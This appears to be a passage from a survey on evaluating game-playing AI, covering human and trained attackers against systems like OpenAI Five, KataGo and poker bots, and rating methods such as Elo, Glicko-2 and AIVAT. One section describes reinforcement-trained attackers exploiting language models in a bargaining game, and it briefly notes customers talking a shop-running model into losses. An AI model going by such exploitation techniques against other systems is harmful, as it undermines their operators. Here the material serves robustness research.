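People found weaknesses by themselves in OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2 as a team of five. It beat the world champion team in April 2019, and OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins for its program. Without them, the program's win rate was about 99.0%. Players who beat the program said they used characters that can turn invisible and attacked undefended buildings in several places at once, which avoided the large battles it excelled at.

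Fewer than 1 team in 100 managed to win. If OpenAI had invited 30 of these teams at random, it would have had about a 24% chance of including at least one winner, and with 100 teams about a 60% chance. A few exhibition matches against professionals could easily have missed whatever the winning teams knew.

Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced a very simple poker program, *local best response*, in 2017 to test leading entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, all of which aimed for equilibrium play. It found weaknesses that years of competition had not made obvious. At each decision, the program calculates how likely the opponent is to hold each possible hand, given the bets so far. It then chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming nobody will bet again after that action.

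This crude attacker plans only one bet ahead, yet it beat each of the competition programs by more than three big blinds a hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The professionals who beat Claudico won far less per hand, but they played a different program and had much less information. They saw only the bets and the cards shown at the end, whereas the local best response must be given how often the program would make each bet with every possible pair of cards so that it can estimate the opponent's hand.

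The same test won nothing from DeepStack, a 2017 program that recalculates its strategy during play. That result sets no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, because the method searches for only one kind of reply. Wang and colleagues note that the method relies on poker-specific knowledge, so they could not use it on Go and trained an attacker instead.

### Trained opponents for language models

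A small language model can learn to take advantage of a much larger one. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attacker based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, trained with reinforcement learning to score higher in a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. Its opponent was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters and stayed fixed during the experiment.

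The attacker did badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, and from then on its score rose while the larger model's fell. A similar experiment against GPT-5 nano had the same outcome. OpenAI does not publish GPT-5 nano's weights, so this result shows that an attacker can be trained just by playing against a model. Both targets used little reasoning and might have been harder to exploit with more.

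The attack did not work against models trained with Advantage Alignment. These models cooperate with a cooperative partner and retaliate against a selfish one, much like the tit-for-tat strategy, in which a player copies the other side's last move. The attacker learned to cooperate with them, because cooperation is the best strategy against an opponent who retaliates. This clear explanation makes the result more convincing than most failed attacks.

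More recent models have a weakness that takes hardly any searching to find. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six of them on matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. In this version the prizes are unequal, so each player has to choose heads with a particular probability to be unpredictable. The researcher collected repeated answers to the same prompts, used half of them to pick the opponent's best reply, and scored that reply on the other half. The table shows how much more the opponent earned than it would have in equilibrium, first when the models chose unaided and then when they had access to a randomizer.

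| Model | Opponent's gain, no randomizer | Opponent's gain, with randomizer |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |

With a randomizer, the results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are consistent with no gain, but Nemotron and Gemma remained clearly exploitable. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, had the same habit in GENSTRAT, but it did them little harm there, partly because few decisions in those card games depend on mixing, whereas every decision in matching pennies does.

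A person could also use this weakness. If a model nearly always picks heads in the same situation, an opponent needs only a few rounds to notice. The pattern would be harder to find in a game where the situation changes every turn, because the researcher's method relies on asking the same question many times.

Trained attackers can also test programs that advise language models. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses a self-play program called Solly to guide a language model's decisions in Liar's Poker, a game of bidding and bluffing. To estimate how exploitable Solly was in a small three-player version of the game, the researchers trained a separate opponent for each seat against fixed copies of it. Further self-play reduced these opponents' earnings, but Solly could still be exploited for about 0.25 units a round.

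In all these experiments the target stayed the same while the attacker learned. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a way to train an attacker against a language model that is also learning. The attacker updates its strategy only after the target has updated several times, so it can learn to influence the target's later behavior. This setup is closer to what people face when a company keeps revising a system in response to complaints.

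### People and trained attackers compared

The two kinds of search differ most in the access they need. The ring attacker repeatedly queried KataGo's network, and the local best response needed the poker programs' complete betting probabilities. The teams that beat OpenAI Five could only play against it. Pelrine had something more useful than either kind of access, a collection of games that another player had already won. A developer can give its own testers all of this, but outsiders can usually only play against the system.

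Programs can also make far more attempts. The ring attacker's training took 2,223 processor-days, and nobody would play thousands of losing games of Go on the chance of finding a flaw. Learning an attack that someone else has found is much quicker. Pelrine tried to copy several of the new attacks in Tseng and colleagues' study, with very different results:

| Attack | Program attacked | Pelrine's result by hand |
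|---|---|---|
| Large ring | KataGo, December 2023, 4,096 visits | Won on the third attempt |
| Ring with a more intricate shape | KataGo, December 2023, 512 visits | Won once, after more than 20 attempts |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023, 1 visit | Won |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023, 256 and 512 visits | Several attempts, no wins |
| Ring | Transformer program, 65,536 visits | Won; the easiest of the attacks to carry out |

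The gift attack fails when people play it by hand, because it works only if KataGo rates the bad move highly but doesn't search it deeply enough to detect the danger. A program that can read KataGo's network can arrange the rest of the board to meet both conditions, but a person apparently can't do so reliably. The trained attacker's 91% win rate therefore greatly overstates the risk from human opponents.

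The flaws people find unaided tend to lie closer to normal play. Go players already knew that programs misread *ladders* (chases that can run across the whole board) and the Flying Dagger (an extremely complicated opening). Wu fixed the ladder problem in KataGo with special code and the Flying Dagger problem by adding examples to its training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program had no such examples. When the professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, the program went wrong early and lost. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the next game, and the program won.

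Rings rarely come up in normal play, and setting one up means spending much of the game on moves that look bad. A strong player would have little reason to try this without knowing that it worked. The trained attacker was not held back by habits of good play. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple hand-written strategies, such as copying KataGo's moves in mirror image, but none worked well once KataGo used even four visits.

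People have an advantage when a system uses language and they can try many kinds of approach with little effort. Customers talked a model that ran a shop into losing money, without training a program or seeing the model's internal workings.

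## Rating scales tied to human players

Testers can seldom find skilled people to play every new model, so many rate the model on a scale that also covers human players. Readers can then compare it with a club player or a grandmaster without a match between them. The reliability of this comparison depends on which games produced the rating, and often few or none of those games involved people.

### Elo and Glicko-2

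The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess players around 1960. A win scores one point and a draw half a point, and player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K = 20, a player rated 200 points above their opponent gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Researchers who already have a full table of results usually fit all the ratings together, choosing the ones that make those results most likely.

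The formula assumes that a single number describes each player's strength, which fails when results form cycles. It also assumes that strength stays constant during the games and that each game is independent of the others. Programs can easily violate the last assumption by playing nearly the same game repeatedly, and a hundred such games provide little more information than one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that the chess models in Game Arena all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so they added a version of the test that starts from 20 common opening positions.

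Glicko-2, a later system by the statistician Mark Glickman, also records how uncertain each rating is. Lichess, a free chess website that many researchers use for testing, uses it to rate players. A new player typically starts at 1500 with a *rating deviation* of 350, which gives a 95% range of 800 to 2200 (two deviations each way). The deviation shrinks as the player completes games and grows during long breaks. A third number, the volatility, lets the rating move faster when a player's results become erratic.

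Glicko-2 also gives less weight to results against opponents whose own ratings are uncertain. It multiplies the rating difference in Elo's formula by

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²D²/π²), with q = (ln 10)/400,

where D is the opponent's deviation. A 200-point favourite has an expected score of 76% against an opponent with a well-established rating, but only 68% against a newcomer with a deviation of 350.

The deviation covers luck in the games but not mistakes in the scale itself. If a program plays 10,000 games against opponents whose ratings are all 300 points too low, its own rating will have a very small deviation but will also be about 300 points too low.

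### Anchors and links

Elo's formula uses only the differences between ratings, so someone has to fix at least one rating before the others mean anything outside the pool of players. An *anchor* is a player whose known rating sets the level for everyone else.

Suppose 20 people have played one another and ten programs have played one another, but no person has played a program. Adding 1,000 points to every program's rating would not change how well the ratings fit the results. Only games between people and programs can show how far apart the two groups are in strength.

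Measuring a rating difference precisely takes many games. Between two evenly matched players, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 680/√n points after n games, ignoring draws. That is 170 points after 16 games and 34 after 400. If one player scores 97%, the margin after 400 games is about 100 points. If one player wins every game, the results set a minimum for the rating difference but no maximum.

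Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, encountered this problem with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. They rated versions of its neural network that used only some of its layers. In one tournament these versions chose their moves partly at random, and the anchor won practically all of its 32,000 games. Sandmann and colleagues therefore warn that the tournament's absolute ratings are meaningless and that only the gaps between versions can be interpreted.

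### ChessBench: one program, two ratings

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) rated one chess program separately against bots and against people. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine of the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters on the resulting dataset, ChessBench. The network plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead.

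The network earned a rating of 2299 in 228 blitz (fast) games on Lichess, almost all against bots. Ruoss and colleagues then had it accept games only from people. After 174 of these games, its rating was 2895, which they describe as grandmaster level.

If both ratings were on the same scale, Elo's formula would turn the 596-point gap into a prediction that the network scores about 97% against an identical copy of itself. Luck could account for perhaps 70 points of the gap.

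Bots were harder for the network to beat than people with the same rating. A bot rated 2300 was about as difficult an opponent as a person rated 2900. In Stratego, by contrast, DeepNash had more difficulty against people than against bots.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible explanations:

- People usually resign hopeless positions, while bots play on. The network sees only the current position and gives many winning moves the same top score, so it can wander between plans and let a won game slip.
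- Few people on Lichess play bots. The two groups have little to link their ratings, so 2300 among bots may mean something different from 2300 among people.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, according to a chess master who looked at its games. Bots may punish these more reliably than people do.

The researchers had already dealt with part of the resignation problem. When the network's five best moves all appeared more than 99% certain to win and Stockfish agreed, they let Stockfish choose among them. Their other results give some support to the second explanation:

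| Program | Tournament among programs | Lichess, mostly against bots | Lichess, only against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 | – |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | 2858 | 2620 | – |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | – |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 2940 | – |

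The network learned to imitate Stockfish running at 0.05 seconds per legal move. Stockfish doesn't share the network's indecision or tactical lapses, and it would beat any grandmaster. Yet its Lichess rating against bots is 2713, below the weaker network's 2895 against people. The most likely reason is that ratings among bots run lower than ratings among people. However, Stockfish played only 30 games against bots. The comparison also can't show how much of the 596-point gap between the network's own ratings against people and bots comes from the separate pools and how much from the network's style.

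Anchoring the tournament column to one player's Lichess rating does not guarantee that the other players' ratings will match. Ruoss and colleagues assigned the largest network its Lichess rating of 2299, so its two ratings agree by construction. The two ratings are also close for both versions of Stockfish, but Leela Chess Zero with search has a tournament rating 238 points above the one it earned in 44 games on Lichess.

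Ruoss and colleagues use "grandmaster level" only for play against people, which is a fair reading of their results. They also warn that an opponent who played the network many times might find its weaknesses, because it plays almost the same way in the same position. A few blitz games against strangers wouldn't test whether repeated play exposes such weaknesses.

### How ratings travel from one study to the next

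Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network and entered it on Lichess, where it reached a blitz rating of 1493. They report that this is better than 51% of the site's players. The rating comes from 55 games, of which about seven (13%) were against people.

Seven games alone would determine a rating only to within about 200 points either way. The comparison with Lichess players therefore depends mainly on games against bots. If bots of this strength are also underrated relative to people, the network would beat more than 51% of players. But the gap between the scales may not be the same at 1500 as at 2300, so there is no simple correction.

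The mix of opponents may also affect what Mészáros and colleagues conclude about Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces start in a random order. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third of six at ordinary chess but fifth at Chess960. On Lichess it did about equally well at both, with ratings of 1550 in bullet (very fast) chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people rely on memorised openings and so, like the network, play worse from unfamiliar starting positions, whereas Stockfish does not.

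That may be right, but only 14% of the network's opponents in bullet were people, compared with 57% in Chess960. If ratings earned against people are higher, as they were in ChessBench, the larger share of people in Chess960 could have hidden a real drop in skill. The test would need the same mix of opponents in both games to separate the effect of the opponents from a change in skill.

Sandmann and colleagues took their anchor from ChessBench. They fixed the rating of Leela's network without search at 2292, the figure from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, and rated everything else relative to it. The overall rating level in that tournament was based on the 228 Lichess games, almost all of which were against bots. Sandmann and colleagues also put their networks on Lichess, where they played only bots. The full network's rating was 2268 in the tournament and between 2099 and 2306 on Lichess,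 depending on the time limit.

None of this weakens the study, which compares layers of one network. But a reader could easily assume that a rating of 2268 means the network plays as well as a human rated 2268, although no person's results had more than a tiny influence on it.

### Engines set to a fixed strength

Testers often replace human opponents with a chess engine set to play below full strength. Stockfish has skill levels from 0 to 20, and it plays inferior moves more often at lower levels. Testers can run thousands of games against these levels and convert the results into a rating.

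*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to rate a chess model that combines networks trained on the games of different grandmasters. The model plays 100 games against each of Stockfish's levels 0 to 5. It starts with the usual Glicko-2 values for an unrated player, while each Stockfish level starts at its official rating. An illegal move loses the game, and a game that reaches 90 moves goes to the side that is ahead in Stockfish's evaluation.

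Frisoni and colleagues let Stockfish examine up to 100,000 positions per move instead of giving it a time limit, so that a faster computer doesn't make it stronger. This makes the test repeatable, but it may also make Stockfish's levels stronger or weaker than when they received their official ratings.

Those official ratings are only distantly connected to human players. Stockfish's developers tied them to CCRL, which ranks chess programs by their games against one another. Other estimates also rely on games between programs. *Effectively estimating Stockfish Levels' ratings*, an article on Lichess, criticises earlier estimates for not explaining their methods, then rates the levels of a related engine through games against bots on Chess.com. How well those ratings describe human strength depends on how well Chess.com rated its bots.

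Estimates of the ratings of Stockfish's levels also disagree. Mészáros and colleagues cite a range of 1350 to 1440 for level 0, while *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) uses about 1300. That paper also tested a model by Ruoss and colleagues against Stockfish's levels and estimated its rating at 2682, which falls between its ratings of 2299 against bots and 2895 against people.

The paper rates its own best text-based model at 2630 by the same method and describes it as stronger than about 90% of human grandmasters. The model won or drew more than half of its games against Stockfish's level 7, which the paper rates at about 2500, but no grandmasters took part. Small choices in the method can also change a rating greatly. A smaller model in the comparison is rated 2000 if only its games with the white pieces count, and 1301 if all its games do.

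Among these chess papers, only Ruoss and colleagues report a rating from games against people alone.

Ratings from different websites can't be mixed either. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tests language models against an engine called Dragon, whose levels come with estimated Chess.com ratings. The average Chess.com rating is 611, and only OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, was rated above it. On Lichess, Mészáros and colleagues' network had a rating of 1493, which was close to the middle of that site's players. A rating of 1000 would therefore be above average on Chess.com and well below average on Lichess.

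Even a weakened engine is too strong to measure the skill of many language models. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) set Stockfish to a rating of 1320 and recorded how far ahead or behind each model was at the end of the game. Five language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, scored close to the minimum, about the same as a player choosing random moves. Such results show that the models are weaker than the engine, but not by how much.

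A weakened engine may also be an odd substitute for a weak human player. It can play several excellent moves and then a senseless one, whereas a beginner tends to make the same kinds of mistake throughout. A model that is good at punishing sudden blunders could earn a high rating against such an engine but do worse against a beginner rated the same as the engine.

### Bots trained on human games

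Maia, a family of chess programs released from 2020 onwards, is meant to solve this problem by imitating people. Its developers trained it on 12 million human games to predict the move that a player of a given rating would make, rather than the best move. A language model can then play against the version that imitates players rated 1100, for example, and face the kinds of mistakes those players make.

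ChessBenchLLM, an online ranking of language models, uses Maia programs with known Lichess ratings as anchors. It also includes a player that moves at random, which gives weak models an opponent they can beat. It assigns this player 400 points by convention, since that is the lowest rating Lichess allows. ChessBenchLLM has no minimum rating, and some models have negative ratings.

A program that imitates someone's moves won't necessarily play at that person's strength. People rated 1100 make many different mistakes, and a program that always picks their most common move may avoid most of those mistakes. Mészáros and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network trained on many people's games played better than any of those people, partly because the individual errors cancelled out.

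If the Maia version trained on games by 1100-rated players actually played at a 1400 level, a language model that broke even with it would appear 300 points weaker than it was. Using the bot's rating from games against people avoids this error, provided it has played enough of them.

Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, reports that Maia-3, the newest version, plays too strongly at low ratings. He scored three human-like bots out of 100 on how well they matched the strength of the players they imitate. Maia-3 scored 56, Allie 2.0 scored 48, and his own Chessbook-1 scored 81. The comparison used 28,000 positions from blitz games played in September 2026, with equal numbers from each rating band, and Stockfish scored every legal move.

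Marcus designed the test and built one of the competitors, so the exact scores deserve some caution. The test also uses single positions rather than whole games against people. But the finding that Maia-3 is too strong at low ratings fits the expected effect of averaging. It matters most for rating weak language models, which requires anchors at those levels.

Maia-3 was also trained only on blitz games and does not account for the clock, so it would not reproduce the hurried mistakes a person makes with ten seconds left. People can also notice during a match that their opponent keeps making the same error and aim for it, which even a perfect imitator of single moves could not do.

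### BotzoneBench's graded programs

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces rating points with a ladder of fixed opponents in eight games, from tic-tac-toe to mahjong. The opponents come from Botzone, a Chinese website where users submit game-playing programs. The opponent at level 0 moves at random. For each higher level, Li and colleagues generally chose programs that win 70% to 90% of their games against the level below. Where they could, they put up to four programs on a level and preferred ones that work in different ways, so that a model could not advance by exploiting a single style.

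A model plays at least 16 games against level 0 and moves up as long as it wins at least half of the decisive games. Against each higher-level program it plays 32 games, or 64 in the card games, with the seats swapped and the same random deals for every model. A new model has to play only the programs on the ladder, not every earlier model. Because the programs stay the same, a level reached in 2026 will mean the same thing in later years.

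The five leading models in the test, all from 2025, reached very different levels. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached level 5 in two of the board games and beat or matched every program available for two-player Texas hold'em. The hold'em ladder is short because Botzone has few strong poker programs. Li and colleagues warn against comparing levels between games, since the steps are not equally large.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Game Arena's chess ranking in February 2026, but in BotzoneBench it lost all 32 games to the lowest-level chess program above random play. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek 3.2 and Qwen3-235B also lost all 32 of their games against that program. GPT-5.2 drew 28, won three and lost one. BotzoneBench excludes draws from the score, so GPT-5.2 scored 75% and moved up a level, where it lost all 32 games.

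How the test presents the position may have contributed. BotzoneBench describes each chess piece with a four-character code that includes whether it has moved, a format the models had probably rarely seen. Unlike Game Arena, it does give them a list of legal moves. A fixed ladder keeps the opponents constant, but a model's level still depends on how the test describes the game.

The ladder is not tied to human strength. Botzone's ratings come from programs playing programs, so level 4 at mahjong could correspond to a good club player or a beginner. Li and colleagues call their scale absolute, which is accurate in that new models do not shift it. Tying the scale to human strength would require human players of known strength to climb the same ladder, but only once per game rather than again for each new model.

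### Human-equivalent ratings for language models

In August 2025, Chessdom published estimated human ratings for the models in Game Arena's first chess contest, including 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. The 291-point gap implies that o3 would score about 84% against Grok 4. The contest could test this directly because each pair of models played more than 40 games.

Games between models determine only the differences between their ratings, so the figure of 1686 must depend on some outside anchor. Chessdom does not identify the anchor or explain the calculation, so readers cannot tell whether 1686 refers to Lichess, Chess.com or tournament chess, or how large its margin of error is.

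The current ratings avoid the problem by making no claim about people. Plomecka and colleagues set the weakest of their 39 models to zero at each game. At chess in November 2026, the leaders were as follows:

| Model | Chess rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 1608–1687 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 1422–1496 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 1400–1467 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1399 | 1352–1438 |
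| Gemini 4 Argon | 1372 | 1334–1406 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1648 and o3's 2025 rating of 1686 have different zero points, so the lower number doesn't show that Carbon is weaker than o3 was. Carbon's rating also can't be compared with the 1325 that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had in February, when a different model was at zero.

One can try to link these ratings to a familiar scale. In *Agent Collectives*, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about level, on average, in 20 games against Stockfish set to 2200. Plomecka and colleagues rate Gemini 4 Carbon 333 points above the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies an expected score of 87% for Carbon against that version. Adding 333 to 2200 gives Carbon a rating of about 2530.

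That figure is probably too high, and every step in the reasoning behind it is weak. Against Stockfish, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its moves from a list that the researchers had drawn from Stockfish's 20 best, rather than finding them itself. Finishing level refers to Stockfish's judgement of the final position, not to games won. The 2200 rating is on Stockfish's own scale, which has the uncertainties described above. The best models of late 2026 are clearly much stronger at chess than those of 2025, but a reliable human rating for them would require games against rated people, or against bots that have played many such people.

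### Correcting a scale with human results

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has maintained a rating list for chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings are based almost entirely on games between programs, so they could rank the programs correctly but still become too high or too low overall compared with human ratings. In 2000 the association compared the list with programs' results against human players and lowered every rating by 100 points.

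The correction lowered every program's rating by 100 points, so the programs' order and their expected scores against one another stayed the same. Before it, a program and a person who were both rated 2600 seemed evenly matched. Afterwards the program was rated 2500, and its expected score against that person was 36%. More games between programs could not have revealed the error, however many were played.

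Such a correction is no longer practical for the best chess engines, because people lose to them almost every time and lopsided results are a poor measure of the gap in strength. A handicap, like the extra stones in Go, can make the games informative again. Language models are still close enough to human strength in many games for matches without a handicap to work.

On TextArena, a website that opened in 2025, people and language models play text-based games, including negotiation and bluffing games. The site rates players with TrueSkill, a Microsoft system that also tracks uncertainty. This links models to people without an engine in between, but TextArena gives all its human players one shared rating, called "Humanity".

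Suppose half of the human games come from experts, who score 90% against a model, and half from beginners, who score 10%. Together they score 50%, so Humanity and the model get the same rating, although the model is much weaker than the experts and much stronger than the beginners. If beginners play a larger share of the games the next month, Humanity's rating falls even though no player has become worse.

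The shared rating also can't show whether individual players learn. If someone lost three times to a model, worked out the patterns in its play and then won ten times in a row, those results would be pooled with everyone else's in Humanity's rating. Separate ratings for regular players would show this improvement and let testers compare a model with its strongest human opponents as well as with the average visitor.

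## What human opposition costs and how to need less of it

It takes many games to follow individual players over time or to measure a model against its strongest human opponents. The minimum number depends on how much luck affects the results, whether the opponents are humans or models.

### How many games a comparison takes

If a player wins each game with probability p and there are no draws, its win rate after n games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For two evenly matched players, this is 5 percentage points after 100 games, so a model that wins 55 of 100 may be no better than its opponent. The table shows how many games testers need for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage at the usual 5% significance level.

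| True win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Programs can easily play this many games. Ruoss and colleagues ran 400 games between every pair of chess programs in their tournament, 22,000 in all, but their network's rating against people is based on only 174.

Larger studies with people are possible when the game is short and popular. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested Allie, a chess program that imitates human players of any chosen strength. Over several weeks on Lichess, four versions of Allie and the older program Maia played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Against opponents ranging from near-beginner to grandmaster level, the best version played within 49 Elo points of their strength on average.

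The precision of an average result depends on the number of people as well as the number of games. Suppose people's true chances of beating a model vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If 780 people play one game each, the standard error of the average is 1.8 points. If eight people share the 780 games, it is about 4 points, because those eight may be unusually good or bad against this model. More games with the same eight people would barely reduce the error.

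Allie's opponents played about three games each. That suits a study of how a program does against people in general, but it gives each player little chance to learn the program's habits. Pim Niemeijer had that chance in his 100 games of Barrage Stratego, but those results come from only one person.

### What the opponents charge

The matches in Game Arena's November data cost about $10 each in usage fees. For poker, prices are available for both human and machine opponents. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had 14 language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) and Facebook AI's account of the six-player program Pluribus (2019) give the prize money for matches against professionals.

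| System tested | Opponents | Hands | Usage fees or prize money | Per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | GTO Wizard AI | 5,000 | $3 | under $0.001 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | GTO Wizard AI | 5,000 | $1,915 | $0.38 |
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 | C$8,750 | C$0.20 |
| Libratus | 4 professionals | 120,000 | $200,000 | $1.67 |
| Pluribus | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | $50,000 | $5.00 |

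The prize money does not include the cost of staff, premises or the programs' computing. In Stratego, Niemeijer earned $1,300 for his 20 games against Ataraxos, or $65 a game. Top poker players can be expensive because, as Provost and colleagues point out, organizers have to pay them about what they could win at high-stakes tables in the same weeks.

With the strongest language models, human players' time may be a bigger obstacle than their fees. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands took 636 hours, or nearly eight minutes a hand. A professional playing one hand at a time would need 80 eight-hour days to play that many, and would spend most of that time waiting. By comparison, the four professionals who faced Libratus each played about 1,500 hands a day.

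### Taking luck out of poker results

Detecting a difference in skill takes far more hands of poker than games of chess. Over Pluribus's 10,000 hands, the standard error of its winnings was 8.8 big blinds per 100 hands, while a strong professional wins about 5. With that much luck, testers would need about 243,000 hands for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that removes much of the luck from each result. It is a more thorough version of dealing every hand twice with the seats swapped. It begins with a value estimate, a rough prediction of how much the program will win from any given situation, and adds a correction for each random event in the hand:

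corrected result = X + Σ [ Σ p(a) v(a) − v(A) ].

X is the amount the program actually won, and the outer sum runs over the random events. For each event, a is a possible outcome, p(a) is its probability, v(a) is the value estimate after it, and A is the outcome that occurred. Each event's correction is the average value before the event minus the value after it, so good luck lowers the corrected result and bad luck raises it.

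Suppose one card in four would complete the program's hand, and the value estimate is +8 big blinds if one is dealt and −2 if not. The average before the deal is 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5. AIVAT adds 0.5 − 8 = −7.5 if the hand is completed and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 if not. Over many deals these corrections average 0.25 × (−7.5) + 0.75 × 2.5 = 0, so they favour neither player.

The corrections still average zero if the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is +4 instead of +8, they become −4.5 and +1.5, and a quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second is again zero. A poor estimate removes less luck, but it doesn't bias the result.

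AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices. If the program bluffs one time in three with a certain hand, AIVAT removes the luck of whether it bluffed this time. It also averages over the private cards the program might have held. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way, so one hand of play shows how the program would have done with many other cards. AIVAT doesn't correct for the opponent's choices, because nobody knows a person's exact probabilities.

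Burch and colleagues measured the effect of these steps on a million hands that a simple program played against itself:

| Luck removed | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Reduction in hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | – |
| Cards dealt | 21.3 | 1.5-fold |
| Cards dealt, with averaging over private cards | 16.1 | 2.6-fold |
| All of these and the program's own choices | 8.1 | 10-fold |

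#### DeepStack and Pluribus

DeepStack's developers could give AIVAT a better value estimate, the one the program used to play. With it, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands. In November and December 2016, 33 professionals lost to DeepStack by 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands. The AIVAT estimate was 48.6, so luck had made little difference to the average, but the margin rose from just over four standard errors above zero to more than 20. Moravčík and colleagues could also judge individual players. Of the 11 who completed the 3,000 hands requested, ten lost by a statistically significant margin.

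The AIVAT correction changed Pluribus's result from a loss of 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 8.8) to a win of 4.8 (standard error 2.5). The two figures are compatible, since the uncorrected one is too imprecise to exclude a win of 4.8. The corrected figure's 95% interval runs from about zero to 10, so Pluribus was probably better than these professionals, but by an uncertain amount.

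Three professionals also played 5,000 hands each against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias lost 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands and Chris Ferguson lost 2.5, with standard errors of about 2. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this form of poker, lost 0.5 with a standard error of 1.0, so the result doesn't show whether he or Pluribus was stronger.

#### Two ways to misuse the method

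The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that nobody chose the value estimate after seeing the hands. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately broke this assumption by adjusting the estimates on the published Pluribus hands to reduce the variation in the results. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to be winning at least 200 big blinds per 100 hands, even though players can only win what others lose. With other estimates, they could "prove" both that every player had won and that every player had lost. Sandholm helped develop Pluribus, and he and Kim stress that the original analysis was sound.

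Testers can also go wrong by stopping as soon as the result looks good. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulates a leaderboard whose organisers keep checking an ordinary 95% interval and stop at the first favourable one. The organisers declared a difference 61% of the time when none existed. The paper proposes using a *confidence sequence* instead, an interval wide enough to remain valid however often someone checks it. An approximate version, used with AIVAT, detected a true advantage of 10 big blinds per 100 hands within 5,000 hands in 81% of simulations.

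Early stopping could save a lot of money, but it suits human opponents less well than model opponents. The calculation for when to stop assumes that the average result stays the same throughout, which isn't true if people are learning. Stopping Libratus's match after a clear lead in the first week would have saved two weeks of play, but it would also have ended the professionals' search for weaknesses.

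#### Why language models lose most of the saving

Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to rank language models, and GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI. Li, Chen and Huang found that AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54 over 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model set-ups.

These savings depend on the opponent being a program. GTO Wizard's software has the exact probability of each choice its own program could make, so it can correct for that side's choices. Language models normally don't give these probabilities, and neither do people, so in a match between the two, testers can correct only for the cards.

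That correction alone reduced the number of hands Burch and colleagues needed by only a third. Kim and Sandholm were similarly limited because they did not have Pluribus's probabilities. An older method of correcting for the cards reduced the standard error of Pluribus's results from 8.8 to 8.5, and their own method reduced it to 7.5. Pluribus's developers had reduced it to 2.5.

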